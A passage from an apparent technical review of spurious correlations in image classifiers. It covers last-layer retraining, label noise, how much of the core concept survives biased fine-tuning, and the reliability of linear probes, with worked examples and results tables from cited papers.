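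The number of features that count matters even more for small groups. Half of the CelebA validation set has 9,934 images, of which 0.9% show blond men. If all 2,048 features of a ResNet-50 count, δ is 0.21, far above the formula's limit of twice the rare group's share, or about 0.018. By analogy with the theory for classes, no weight would then equalise the errors. If only three features count, δ is 0.0003 and weighting should work well.

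Experiments disagree on whether subsampling the larger groups works better than weighting or resampling the smaller ones. Hill and colleagues found that it did on CelebA. LaBonte and colleagues found little difference on that dataset, with 88.1% for subsampling and 87.0% for resampling. On CivilComments, they found that resampling did better, by 81.8% to 79.2%.

### Errors in the labels

Even a low error rate in group labels can do great damage, because a small fraction of a large group may be as big as an entire small group. Suppose 5% of the background labels in the Waterbirds training set are wrong, at random. About 53 of the 1,057 waterbirds on water would then be labeled "land", as would about 53 of the 56 waterbirds that really are on land. About half of the waterbirds in the rare "land" group would therefore be on water, and the rare group of landbirds labeled "water" would have the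 same problem.

If a subset were balanced with these labels, about 75% of its images would still have the matching background, instead of 50%. In the earlier two-feature example, the new layer would give the background a weight of about 1.1 when it should be zero.

*Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise* (Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues, 2024) shows in theory and in experiments that errors in group labels harm both subsampling and weighting by group. It also proposes a way to retrain the output layer without group labels. On several datasets, this method outperformed the best methods that rely on group labels once 5% of those labels were wrong.

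Methods without group labels are vulnerable to wrong class labels instead. If someone has labelled an ordinary landbird as a waterbird, a good network will give "waterbird" a low probability p, and AFR will weight the image heavily, as it would a rare example. At γ = 4.4, an image with p = 0.02 gets 60 times the weight of one in the same class with p = 0.95. *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (2024) addresses wrong labels in retraining without group labels. It assumes that the encoder was trained on clean labels, but cites evidence that representations usually tolerate label errors well. If so, it is more important to check the labels in the small retraining set than those in the encoder's training data.

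## How much of the core concept survives biased fine-tuning?

A new output layer can only use what the encoder still represents. To measure this, Kirichenko and colleagues fine-tuned networks on versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird more or less often. They tested each network, without retraining its output layer, on ordinary photographs and on the same birds against plain grey. The table gives worst-group accuracy, which for the grey images is the accuracy on whichever bird type the network classifies less well.

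| Training images | Tested on photographs | Tested on birds against grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches 50% of the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background always matches | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds against grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The third network was fine-tuned without any images of birds on the wrong background, so its training images gave it no reason to classify the bird rather than the background. It scored 38.4% on photographs but 94% when the backgrounds were removed, about the same as the network trained on balanced data. Results were similar when the task was to classify the background instead. With bird and background perfectly correlated in the training data, worst-group accuracy was 36.1% on photographs and 92.7% on backgrounds without birds.

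The network in the last row of the table saw only grey backgrounds in fine-tuning, so it can't have learned from those images that water goes with waterbirds. Its worst-group accuracy on photographs was still only 75.2%, close to that of the network trained with the 95% correlation. Failing to learn to ignore scenery can apparently lower worst-group accuracy about as much as learning to rely on it.

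All four networks started from ImageNet weights, and ImageNet contains many birds. The experiment therefore shows that biased fine-tuning didn't erase the concept, but not that a network could have learned it from biased data.

### Networks trained from scratch

Kirichenko and colleagues trained small networks from random weights on "Dominoes" images, each made of two pictures stacked vertically. The top picture is the spurious feature, a handwritten 0 or 1, which are very easy to tell apart. The bottom picture is the core feature, which is a 7 or a 9 in one dataset, a coat or a dress in another, and a car or a truck in the third.

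When the two halves always matched in training, the networks relied entirely on the top half and scored 0% on the worst group. Kirichenko and colleagues then fitted a logistic regression to the frozen representations, using images in which the halves were independent. For the digits and the clothes, this classifier was highly accurate even in the worst group. On images of coloured digits, they found that a linear classifier could also read the digit from the representations of networks with 0% worst-group accuracy.

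But an encoder that has learned to recognise the strokes of a 0 or a 1 may produce features that also happen to distinguish coats from dresses, so good decoding doesn't prove that a network learned the core feature. As a control, Kirichenko and colleagues trained encoders on the top halves alone and tried to decode the bottom halves from those encoders' features.

| Core feature | Decoded from an encoder trained on 0s and 1s only | Decoded after training with a perfect correlation |
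|---|---|---|
| 7 or 9 | 92.5% | 99% |
| Coat or dress | 92.1% | About the same as the control |
| Car or truck | 61.4% | About the same as the control |

The fine-tuned encoder clearly beat the control only on digits. On clothes, an encoder that had never seen clothes matched its high accuracy. On cars and trucks, both results were not far above the 50% expected from guessing, so with a perfect correlation and a much harder core feature, a new output layer had little to use.

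When the halves matched in only 99% or 95% of the training images, however, decoding beat the control on all three datasets and came close to the accuracy of a network trained with the top half blacked out. A few counterexamples were enough for the network to learn the core feature, even where it relied mostly on the other one.

### Information that a linear layer can't use

When decoding fails, the information may be gone, or it may be present in a form that a linear layer can't read. The earlier toy example can be changed to show the second case. There, the encoder supplied the bird reading c and the background reading s, each +1 or −1, as separate entries. Now suppose that it has already added them up, with the weights from ordinary training, and passes on only the total:

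z = 2.197c + 2.944s

The four combinations give four values of z.

| Bird reading | Background | z |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | Land | −5.141 |
| Waterbird | Land | −0.747 |
| Landbird | Water | 0.747 |
| Waterbird | Water | 5.141 |

The output layer can only choose a cut-off on z and decide which side to call "waterbird". Because the bird types alternate down the table, no cut-off separates them. If high values mean "waterbird", a cut-off low enough to include waterbirds on land also includes landbirds on water. Reversing the direction is worse, because the two largest groups then can't both be classified correctly. Every choice leaves at least one group at 0% accuracy, however much balanced data is available.

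Yet z still determines c exactly. The bird is a waterbird if z is above 2.944 or between −2.944 and 0, and a landbird otherwise. A small nonlinear network could learn this rule from the frozen encoder's output. A linear layer could also classify the birds correctly if another entry let it cancel the background, as described earlier. With 2,048 entries, retraining the output layer therefore fails completely only if the encoder has mixed bird type and background in nearly the same proportion in every entry.

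Some evidence suggests that encoders usually represent core and spurious features separately. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) trained two-layer networks on strings of +1s and −1s in which one set of positions determined the core feature and another set determined the spurious one. Late in training, the hidden neurons fell into two groups, one with large weights on the core positions and the other on the spurious positions. Retraining the output layer on balanced data worked mainly by lowering its weights on the second group.

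It is harder to tell what a neuron responds to in image networks. Qiu, Kuang and Goel fitted one output layer to the core feature and another to the spurious feature, and found that very few neurons had large weights in both. This suggests some separation in the last layer, though their main dataset makes separation more likely by putting the two features in different inputs. The separation isn't always complete, since some neurons in Le and colleagues' skin-lesion network responded to both lesions and patches. Similar mixing may explain part of the shape-bias gap described earlier.

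### Pretraining and architecture

In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) used DFR to measure how well encoders represented the core feature. They trained encoders in many different ways, fitted a new output layer to each on group-balanced data, and measured the resulting worst-group accuracy.

Correcting for groups while training the encoder made little difference once the output layer was replaced. On Waterbirds, a new output layer raised the result of ordinary training from 68.8% to 91.1%, while the Group DRO result went from 90.6% to 90.0%. Across six image and text datasets, no method that corrected for groups or classes beat ordinary training by more than 1 or 2 points when both had new output layers. The best Group DRO networks gained nothing from a new layer, which suggests that Group DRO had mostly improved the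 output weights rather than the features.

Other ways to limit overfitting, such as strong weight decay and early stopping, also often raised the accuracy of the original network without improving its encoder. On CelebA, the network trained with no weight decay was the worst before the repair and the best after it, so choosing the network with the highest worst-group accuracy before the repair would have meant rejecting the best encoder.

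The starting weights mattered much more. A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet reached 88.2% with a new output layer and no fine-tuning on Waterbirds, compared with 92.9% after fine-tuning. ConvNeXt Large, a bigger network, reached 94.0% without fine-tuning and 94.3% with it. It was pretrained on a version of ImageNet whose roughly 22,000 classes include many of the Waterbirds species. Randomly initialised networks did poorly on Waterbirds and somewhat better on CelebA.

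Izmailov and colleagues conclude that Waterbirds is a poor test of how well a network learns features, especially after large-scale pretraining. The 94% on grey backgrounds therefore mostly reflects features the network learned in pretraining and kept through the biased fine-tuning.

The other datasets give a better idea of what networks learn from biased data. On CelebA, fine-tuning improved every encoder tested and raised the best result from 88.3% to 92.2%. It also helped consistently on chest X-rays and satellite images, which look little like ImageNet photographs.

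Architecture mattered mainly through its effect on average accuracy. On three of the four image datasets, networks with higher average accuracy before the output layer was retrained had higher worst-group accuracy afterward. This relationship was roughly linear and held for both convolutional networks and vision transformers. Chest X-rays were the exception because retraining the output layer rarely helped there. Average accuracy is therefore useful for choosing an encoder, but it is a poor indicator of how biased the network's predictions are before retraining.

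Some training choices did damage the core feature. Erasing random rectangles from the training images, a common way to reduce overfitting, lowered accuracy on Waterbirds after the output layer was retrained. Izmailov and colleagues suspect that a rectangle can hide a whole bird but seldom hides the whole background, which makes the background the more reliable cue.

### When the core feature is harder to learn

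Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, found cases in which a network lost the better feature. Their inputs were 32-bit strings. A single linear layer could extract an easy feature from the first 16 bits, while extracting the difficult feature from the other 16 required a nonlinear calculation. The difficult feature matched the label 90% of the time, and they varied how often the easy feature matched it.

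When the easy feature matched the label 80% of the time, the network relied on it more than on the difficult feature, even though the difficult feature predicted the label better. Hermann and Lampinen could decode the difficult feature well only from networks that were using it, and nonlinear decoders did little better than linear ones. In the collapsed example, a nonlinear rule recovers everything, but here the last hidden layer seems not to have contained the difficult feature in any readily usable form.

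In a related experiment on images of coloured, textured shapes, two features each predicted the label perfectly. The networks favoured one of them, and the other was sometimes harder to decode than from an untrained network. The networks favoured colour over shape and shape over texture, which matches how easily each feature could be decoded before training. Decoding candidate features from the untrained network is therefore a low-compute way to predict which one might dominate.

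The image experiments used full-sized networks, including ResNet-50, but the network for the bit data was small and was trained on only 256 examples. All the networks started from random weights. Kirichenko and colleagues accept that the core feature can be lost but argue that it survives in many practical cases. The two sets of results are compatible, since networks seem to lose the core feature only when it is much harder to learn than the spurious one and they have little opportunity to learn it.

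*Complexity Matters* offers an explanation of how a spurious feature holds back the core one. Let λ be the share of training examples in which the two features agree. If a network has learned the spurious feature completely and the core feature not at all, it gives the correct class a probability of λ when the features agree and 1 − λ when they conflict.

The logistic loss pushes on the weights in proportion to the remaining error, which is one minus the probability of the correct class. The examples that agree contribute λ(1 − λ) to the average error, and those that conflict contribute (1 − λ)λ. Together they make 2λ(1 − λ). A network with no spurious feature to use would start with an error of 1/2 on every example. The spurious feature has therefore multiplied the push towards learning the core feature by

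4λ(1 − λ)

| Share of examples in which the features agree | Push towards the core feature |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 90% | 0.36 |
| 95% | 0.19 |
| 99% | 0.04 |
| 100% | 0 |

When the spurious feature matches the label in 95% of training examples, as in Waterbirds, the network starts learning the core feature at about a fifth of the normal speed. At 99%, learning is slow but still possible, and the networks in Qiu, Kuang and Goel's simulations eventually learned the core feature perfectly. At 100%, the training signal for the core feature disappears once the network predicts the label confidently from the spurious feature. This fits the Dominoes results, where having just 1% of mismatched images made a large difference.

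The simulations drew fresh examples at every step, so the networks never ran out of mismatched cases. With a limited training set, slow learning also meant lower final accuracy. An easier spurious feature did more harm because the network learned it sooner, leaving less time before the training signal for the core feature weakened. Even a spurious feature almost as complex as the core one slowed learning. A very small network may also have too few neurons left for the core feature after using others for the spurious one.

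The formula describes a network that has not yet learned the core feature. A pretrained network that can already recognise birds is in a much better position, which is another reason Waterbirds results may be too optimistic for tasks unlike anything in the pretraining data.

### Wrong labels make the encoder worse

Unreliable labels can also put the core feature at a disadvantage. In *Freeze then Train*, Ye, Zou and Zhang (2022) compare two kinds of noise. Core noise is disagreement between the core feature and the label, as when someone mislabels a bird. Spurious noise is disagreement between the spurious feature and the label, as when a waterbird appears on land.

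They analyse a two-layer linear network that predicts a number. Write σ_c² for the variance of the core noise and σ_s² for that of the spurious noise. The loss is lowest when the network gives the core feature a share of the weight equal to

α = σ_s² / (σ_c² + σ_s²)

and the spurious feature the rest. The noisier feature gets less weight, as it would in any sensible average of two measurements.

If the encoder has merged the features in this proportion, a new output layer has to multiply the result by 1/α to restore the core feature to full strength. This also multiplies the noise from the spurious feature, which no longer says anything about the label. Full rescaling gives an error equal to the smallest achievable one times

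1 + σ_c² / σ_s²

The error is 25% above the minimum when the core variance is a quarter of the spurious variance. When the core variance is four times the spurious variance, α is only 0.2 and the error is five times the minimum. The output layer can rescale less, but then it underestimates the core feature. Ye, Zou and Zhang prove that when the core noise is larger than the spurious noise, the error stays above the minimum however long the encoder trains.

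To test this on images, they flipped some of the class labels in Waterbirds, where the spurious noise is 5%. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on the noisy labels, retrained its output layer on labels with the same noise, and tested it on correct labels. For comparison, they fitted an output layer to features taken from the pretrained network by principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the representations vary most. They reported the lower of the accuracies on land and on water.

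| Wrong class labels | Fine-tuned encoder | Pretrained features | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.0% | 93.2% | 94.8% |
| 4% | 92.8% | 92.6% | 93.2% |
| 6% | 90.8% | 93.0% | 93.3% |
| 10% | 87.6% | 93.1% | 93.1% |

The fine-tuned encoder loses 7.4 points, while the pretrained features lose almost nothing. Both output layers were fitted to equally noisy labels, so the loss must come from how fine-tuning changed the encoder. Fine-tuning becomes harmful at about 6% wrong labels, just above the spurious noise, as the theory predicts. The threshold isn't exact, however, because fine-tuning still helped slightly on CelebA with 10% wrong labels and 6% spurious noise.

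The last column shows Freeze then Train, the method the paper is named after. It freezes a set of pretrained features and fine-tunes a second copy of the network to supply the rest. This keeps useful features available even if training on the labels would do little to preserve them, but it doubles the size of the network.

This complicates the earlier comparison of label errors. The evidence that representations tolerate wrong labels well may apply to ordinary classification but not when a spurious feature matches those labels better than the core feature does. In that case, cleaning only the small retraining set won't be enough.

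### Distortion and forgetting

Fine-tuning can damage useful features even when the training data contains no spurious correlation. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues attribute this to the way the encoder and output layer change together (*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, 2022).

Suppose, for example, that a network with two inputs should output x₁ + x₂, and that its pretrained encoder computes this sum as its only feature. The output layer multiplies the feature by v, which starts at zero. In the fine-tuning data, x₂ is always zero.

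Training only the output layer gives v = 1, which is right for every input. Training both layers in very small steps also changes the encoder's weight on x₁, but the encoder's weight on x₂ never receives a gradient. Training ends with the feature 1.272x₁ + x₂ and v = 0.786. Since 1.272 × 0.786 = 1, the network is correct on all its training data. But when x₂ varies, its contribution to the output is 21% too small.

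Fitting v again on more varied data would reduce the error but not remove it, because no multiple of 1.272x₁ + x₂ equals x₁ + x₂. The error arises because v started far from its final value, so the encoder changed to make up part of the difference. Kumar and colleagues therefore recommend training the output layer first and then fine-tuning the whole network. In the example, v would already be 1 when fine-tuning began, so nothing would need to change.

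The experiments testing this idea used ten pairs of datasets, and the networks trained only on the first dataset in each pair. In one pair, for instance, the network trained on sketches and then had to classify photographs and paintings.

| What was trained | Same kind of images | Different kind of images |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Output layer only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Output layer, then whole network | 85.7% | 68.9% |

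Kumar and colleagues also measured how far the representations moved during fine-tuning. On one animal dataset, the average distance was 0.0188 for images like those in training and 0.0167 for the others, a modest difference in the predicted direction. When they trained the output layer first, both distances were less than a tenth as large. Fine-tuning the whole network still did better when the two datasets were nearly alike or the pretrained features were of lower quality.

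None of these output layers was fitted to balanced data, so the table doesn't measure how well DFR would work after distortion. Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023) come closer to measuring the encoder itself in *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*. They fit a linear probe for a different task before and after fine-tuning and call a drop in its accuracy "concept forgetting".

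Most of the experiments used CLIP, a network pretrained on 400 million captioned images. For each of five fine-tuning datasets, the table shows the average change in probe accuracy on other datasets. The last column shows the results when fine-tuning included a penalty for changing the activations in several layers.

| Fine-tuned on | Ordinary fine-tuning | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers | −11.1 points | −0.7 |
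| Handwritten digits | −8.8 | +1.8 |
| Satellite images | −5.7 | +0.9 |
| Cars | −1.6 | −0.4 |
| ImageNet | −1.3 | +0.1 |

Forgetting was worst after fine-tuning on digits, which involve few of the concepts CLIP had learned, and mild after fine-tuning on ImageNet's thousand varied classes. Training the output layer first, as Kumar and colleagues recommend, helped only partly, and the loss after fine-tuning on house numbers was still 8.7 points. The penalty worked better and only slightly reduced accuracy on the fine-tuning task, from 97.3% to 97.0% for house numbers.

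Larger networks forgot less. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, the average drop on five other datasets was 2.9 points for a medium-sized CLIP network and 2.3 for a large one. For DINOv2, a 2023 network pretrained on images without labels, the drops were 2.7 and 1.9. DINOv2 is the newest vision model in the experiments described here, and most of the evidence on spurious correlations comes from ResNets several years older. The trend suggests that current models would retain more, but tests on networks from 2023 and earlier can't establish how much more.

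These losses concern concepts that the fine-tuning task didn't need. A core concept is usually safer, because it reduces the training loss on every image where the spurious feature misleads. If there are no such images, or if wrong labels outweigh them, training does no more to preserve the core concept than to preserve an unrelated one.

### Fine-tuning the whole network again

Fine-tuning all the weights on clean data, the obvious remedy if the encoder has lost the core feature, can leave the network relying on the spurious feature, according to *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2022).

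They call two networks mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input leave the loss of both unaffected. A network that ignores backgrounds, for example, isn't mechanistically similar to one that uses them, even if both are equally accurate on the training data. To create such pairs, they added a small box to each training image of everyday objects, in a position that depended on the class. Networks trained with the boxes relied on them and did badly when the boxes were placed at random.

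They then looked at networks whose weights lie on the straight line between two trained networks:

θ(t) = (1 − t)θ₁ + tθ₂, for t between 0 and 1

There is a barrier between two networks if the loss somewhere along the line between their weights rises above the level expected from the losses at the two ends. Lubana and colleagues argue that if a barrier remains after the neurons are reordered to match, the networks must use different mechanisms. There is usually no barrier between a network's weights before and after ordinary fine-tuning, so they infer that fine-tuning may not have changed the mechanism.

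The inference is weaker than the argument about barriers, since the absence of a barrier doesn't prove that two networks work the same way. But there is also a simple reason to expect the problem. If the clean images just lack the misleading cue, a network's response to the cue doesn't increase the loss, so training gets no signal to remove it. The response does increase the loss on images where the cue is present but uninformative, like those in DFR's balanced set.

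Lubana and colleagues propose a fine-tuning method designed to move the network across a barrier. On their synthetic datasets, it reduced reliance on the cue more than DFR did. Those networks were trained from scratch with a very easy cue, and the encoder is most likely to lack the core feature under these conditions.

Layers other than the last can also be retrained on their own. *Surgical Fine-Tuning* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2022), which Kirichenko and colleagues cite, found that the best layers to retrain depend on how the new data differs from the old. For blurred or otherwise corrupted images, retraining the first few layers worked best, because the damage affects the input before the network has computed any useful features. Retraining the output layer can fix the problem when the features are intact but their relationship to the labels has changed.

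## What can a probe show about whether the core concept was preserved?

Much of the evidence in the last section came from probes. Kirichenko and colleagues decoded coats and dresses from frozen encoders, and Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues measured forgetting by the drop in a probe's accuracy. But a probe's accuracy depends on the examples, the preprocessing and the type of classifier as well as on the encoder, so a probe can reach 95% with an encoder that represents the bird very well or with one that hardly represents it.

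### How to fit and score a linear probe

To test whether an encoder represents bird type, a researcher would:

1. Freeze the network, run labelled photographs through it and save the activations of one layer, giving a vector h for each photograph.
2. Label each vector with the true bird type, whatever the network predicted.
3. Set some photographs aside for testing, and rescale each entry of the vectors using the mean and standard deviation of the rest.
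4. Fit a linear classifier to the rest, choosing the strength of its penalty on a validation set.
5. Measure its accuracy on the test photographs.

For K classes, the classifier in step 4 computes

P(class k | h) = exp(aₖ·h + bₖ) / (sum of exp(aⱼ·h + bⱼ) over all classes j)

The accuracy in step 5 means little until we compare it with the accuracy of always guessing the most common class. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) fitted probes to the language model BERT. Their probe for named entities, such as people and places, was 93.5% accurate, compared with 86.1% for guessing. Their probe for whether a word starts a phrase was less accurate, at 85.1%, but it improved on guessing by far more, because guessing was only 59.3% accurate.

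The choice of layer also affects what a probe can show. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) fits a probe after every layer and reports the highest test accuracy. This makes sense when testing whether information has disappeared, because the claim then has to hold even at the layer where the probe does best. But it slightly inflates evidence that information survived, since the highest of many test scores is partly luck. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) discard one of their older results for this reason in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*.

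### The retrained output layer is already a probe

If the probed property is the label and the probed layer is the last one before the output, the five steps above describe last-layer retraining. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) describes DFR as fitting a linear probe to group-balanced data, and *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* uses "linear probing" as another name for training only the output layer.

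Suppose DFR reaches 93% worst-group accuracy, and a linear probe on the same representation also identifies the bird type with 93% accuracy. These results count as one piece of evidence, so the probe doesn't independently explain why the repair worked. If the two scores differ, the cause must be the data or the fitting procedure. The *Reproducibility study*'s version of DFR, which had only 32 images in most cases, could easily score below a well-fitted probe.

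A probe adds new information when it differs from the repair in some important way. For example, it could read an earlier layer, or use a nonlinear classifier, which might recover a concept that no output layer can use. It could also test for a property the output layer never had to predict, such as the bird's species. Applying the same probe to a different encoder is also informative, and most of the controls below do this.

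### When the probe learns the task itself

A probe is trained on labelled examples, so it may learn the answers from them rather than find a concept that the network already represents. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech, using 45 tags. For comparison, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and used that tag wherever the word appeared. Grammatical knowledge doesn't help with this control task, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag.

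They call the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task the probe's selectivity.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes do equally well on the real task, but the large nonlinear one can memorise almost anything. This is the main argument for linear probes, although they can memorise a good deal too, reaching 71.2% accuracy on random tags. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, notes that low selectivity leaves open whether the property is present.

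The same problem can arise on Waterbirds, where the label depends only on the species. A probe could score well by memorising which species count as waterbirds, even if the encoder represents nothing that seabirds and ducks have in common. The matching control would label each species "waterbird" or "landbird" at random. One could also fit the probe on some species and test it on others. *Two Timescales of Forgetting* uses a similar design for networks that lose some rules during fine-tuning. It fits the probe only on sequences that follow the remaining rules, so the probe can't relearn the deleted ones from its training data.

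*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the random tags in control tasks don't resemble language, because each word always gets the same tag, while "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that looked unselective because it reached 74.5% on random tags, although other tests in the same study suggested the opposite. High accuracy on random tags can come from the representation rather than the probe, because any word-based labelling is easier to learn when the representation clearly identifies each word.

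Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much data the probe needs as well as how accurate it becomes. Imagine sending the labels, in as few bits as possible, to someone who already has the representations. The sender transmits a first block of t₁ labels without any help from a probe, which costs log₂ K bits each. Both sides then fit a probe to the labels sent so far, use its probabilities to compress the next block, and repeat. The total is

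L = t₁ log₂ K − (sum of log₂ p(label) over the later examples)

where p(label) is the probability that the most recent probe gave to the correct label.

Suppose there are 1,000 photographs and two classes. If 100 labels are enough to fit a probe that gives the correct class a probability of 0.95, the first 100 labels take 100 bits to encode and the other 900 take 0.074 bits each, for a total of 167 bits. If the probe needs 500 labels to reach that probability, the total is 537 bits. The final accuracy is the same in both cases, but the concept is much easier to extract in the first.

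Description length can show that embeddings encode real parts of speech better than random tags, even when a probe is more accurate on the random tags. On ELMo's word embeddings, a probe with two hidden layers was 93.7% accurate for the real tags and 96.3% for the random ones. The description lengths were 173 kilobits for the real tags and 302 for the random ones, and a shorter length indicates better encoding.

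### Untrained networks, pretrained networks and simple statistics

Even a probe that memorises nothing may pick up something that was obvious in the input. Voita and Titov replaced every layer of ELMo above the word embeddings with random weights, and a probe for parts of speech still reached 95.7% accuracy, compared with 97.8% for the trained network. The description length was 294 kilobits with random weights and 192 with trained ones, so training had made the property easier to extract, but most of the accuracy didn't depend on training those layers.

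Probing an untrained network shows what the architecture passes on from the input. To find out whether fine-tuning preserved a concept, we also need to probe the pretrained network. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, report results for untrained, pretrained and fine-tuned networks. They ran BERT on pairs of sentences and tested whether a linear probe could detect when every word of the second sentence also appeared in the first. Compression is the number of bits needed without a probe divided by the description length, so higher compression means the information is easier to extract.

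| Network | Probe accuracy | Compression |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 59.7% | 1.4 |
| Pretrained | 77.4% | 1.9 |
| Fine-tuned | 88.8% | 3.2 |

Comparing the 88.8% with the first two rows shows that fine-tuning made the property considerably more readable. Without those rows, we couldn't rule out that the 88.8% was left over from pretraining. Word overlap is a spurious feature in this task, but the same three-row comparison would also work for a core concept. It would be especially useful on Waterbirds, because the pretrained network can already distinguish the birds well.

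A classifier that never uses the network gives another baseline. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, compared probes for harmful requests with a text classifier that used only short sequences of characters. Both were scored by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. On a collection where both harmful and harmless requests contained alarming words, the probes scored 0.88 to 0.93 and the text classifier scored 0.73. On a second collection, the probes scored 0.03 to 0.20 higher than the text classifier. For photographs of birds, a classifier that uses only the average colours of the image would be a comparable baseline.

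### When the background stands in for the bird

The most serious error a probe can make on biased data is to use the spurious feature instead of the core one. In the earlier two-feature example, where the background matched the label 95% of the time, a probe fitted to the two readings would score as follows.

| Probe fitted on | Tested on | Bird reading right 90% of the time | Bird reading right 60% of the time |
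|---|---|---|---|
| Skewed data | Skewed data | 95% | 95% |
| Skewed data | Balanced data | 50% | 50% |
| Balanced data | Either | 90% | 60% |

Only the probe fitted on balanced data distinguishes the encoder that preserved the core concept well from the one that didn't. A probe fitted on skewed data relies on the background, so even when tested on balanced data, it would make a well-preserved concept look lost.

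If balanced data isn't available, a control task can at least reveal the problem. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes language models at successive positions in a chain of reasoning, where the position alone partly predicts the label. Its control shuffles the labels among examples at the same position. On Waterbirds, we could shuffle the bird labels among photographs with the same kind of background. A probe fitted to the shuffled labels of the skewed training set could still score about 95%, so a score of 97% with the real labels would be only 2 points better.

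### Why a probe can mix features even when it doesn't need to

In the example above, the probe used the background because that improved its accuracy. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that a probe can use the wrong feature even when the right one gives 100% accuracy.

Their proof concerns maximum-margin classifiers, which depend only on the examples closest to the boundary. Suppose the correct label y is +1 or −1, and there are two kinds of photograph:

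| | Bird reading | Background reading |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear bird, matching background | y | y |
| Clear bird, conflicting background | 3y | −y |

A probe that uses only the bird reading classifies every photograph correctly, with a smallest margin of 1. If the background gets the same weight as the bird and the weight vector still has length 1, the margin rises to (1 + 1)/√2 = 1.41 for the unclear birds and is (3 − 1)/√2 = 1.41 for the clear ones. No other weighting gives a larger smallest margin, so the maximum-margin probe relies on the background as much as on the bird. For an unclear bird on a conflicting background, the two readings cancel and the probe does no better than chance.

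The number of photographs of each kind makes no difference here. Even with equal numbers, when the background matches the label exactly half the time, the probe still uses the background. Balancing the groups therefore doesn't guarantee that the probe will ignore the background, because the hard examples may still favour one background. A penalty on the weights or some overlap between the classes would change the exact solution.

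Kumar, Tan and Sharma propose a spuriousness score to measure how much a probe depends on the wrong feature. Adapted to this case, it is

ψ = |1 − A / A*|

where A is the probe's accuracy on birds with conflicting backgrounds, and A* is the accuracy on the same birds of a second probe, fitted only to photographs with one kind of background. The second probe has no opportunity to learn the correlation. If A is 60% and A* is 90%, the score is 0.33.

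### Whitening

Holstege and colleagues identify another reason for a probe to favour the spurious feature, which is that it often varies more. Consider the usual L2 penalty, with strength τ. Let λₖ be the variance of the representations along direction k, and let vₖ measure how much that direction contributes to variation in the probe's scores. The penalty then equals

τ · (sum of vₖ² / λₖ over all directions k)

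If the background direction has 25 times the variance of the bird direction, the same contribution from the background adds only a twenty-fifth as much to the probe's L2 penalty. A probe therefore tends to use the background even when the bird is just as informative.

Whitening removes this advantage by transforming the data so that every direction has variance 1. Rescaling each entry separately, as in step 3, doesn't do this. If 100 entries all carry the same background signal, each has variance 1 after rescaling, but the direction that combines them has variance 100.

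The experiments used a ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text, with probes fitted to the skewed training data. On Waterbirds, whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points over unprocessed representations and by 23.6 points over rescaled ones. It also helped on CelebA, but made no significant difference on MultiNLI, perhaps because negation words aren't a high-variance feature. Whitening also improved DFR on Waterbirds, even though DFR uses balanced data.

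These differences came from fitting probes to the same frozen encoders, so a gap of 10 or 20 points between two probe scores doesn't necessarily show that one encoder lost information. Fine-tuning might leave the bird fully readable and only increase the variance of the background. Comparing the pretrained and fine-tuned networks with and without whitening would help distinguish these cases. But whitening can amplify noise, especially when there are about as many features as examples, so Holstege and colleagues use a version that limits this amplification.

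### Refitted and frozen probes

A researcher can compare a pretrained encoder with its fine-tuned successor by fitting a new probe to each, or by fitting one probe to the pretrained encoder and applying it unchanged to the fine-tuned one. Ravulapalli and Chadha call these refitted and frozen probes. A refitted probe tests whether the information is still linearly readable, while a frozen probe tests whether it is still encoded in nearly the same way.

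If the pretrained encoder stored bird type in its first entry and the fine-tuned one stored it in the second, a refitted probe would work perfectly and a frozen one would fail. A frozen probe's failure is therefore weak evidence that a concept has been lost. Ravulapalli and Chadha saw a milder version of this in a language model trained to write code. During training, the accuracy of a frozen probe fell from 86.4% to 71.4%, while that of refitted probes fell only to 79.2%. The drop in refitted accuracy suggests that some linearly readable information was lost as well, but the gap between frozen and refitted accuracy can't be divided neatly into information that moved and information that was lost.

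*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) tests for movement by fitting a linear map plus a shift between the old and new networks' activations on the same inputs, without using labels. This restored the old probe's performance in all nine cases. A pure rotation recovered about half of the lost performance.

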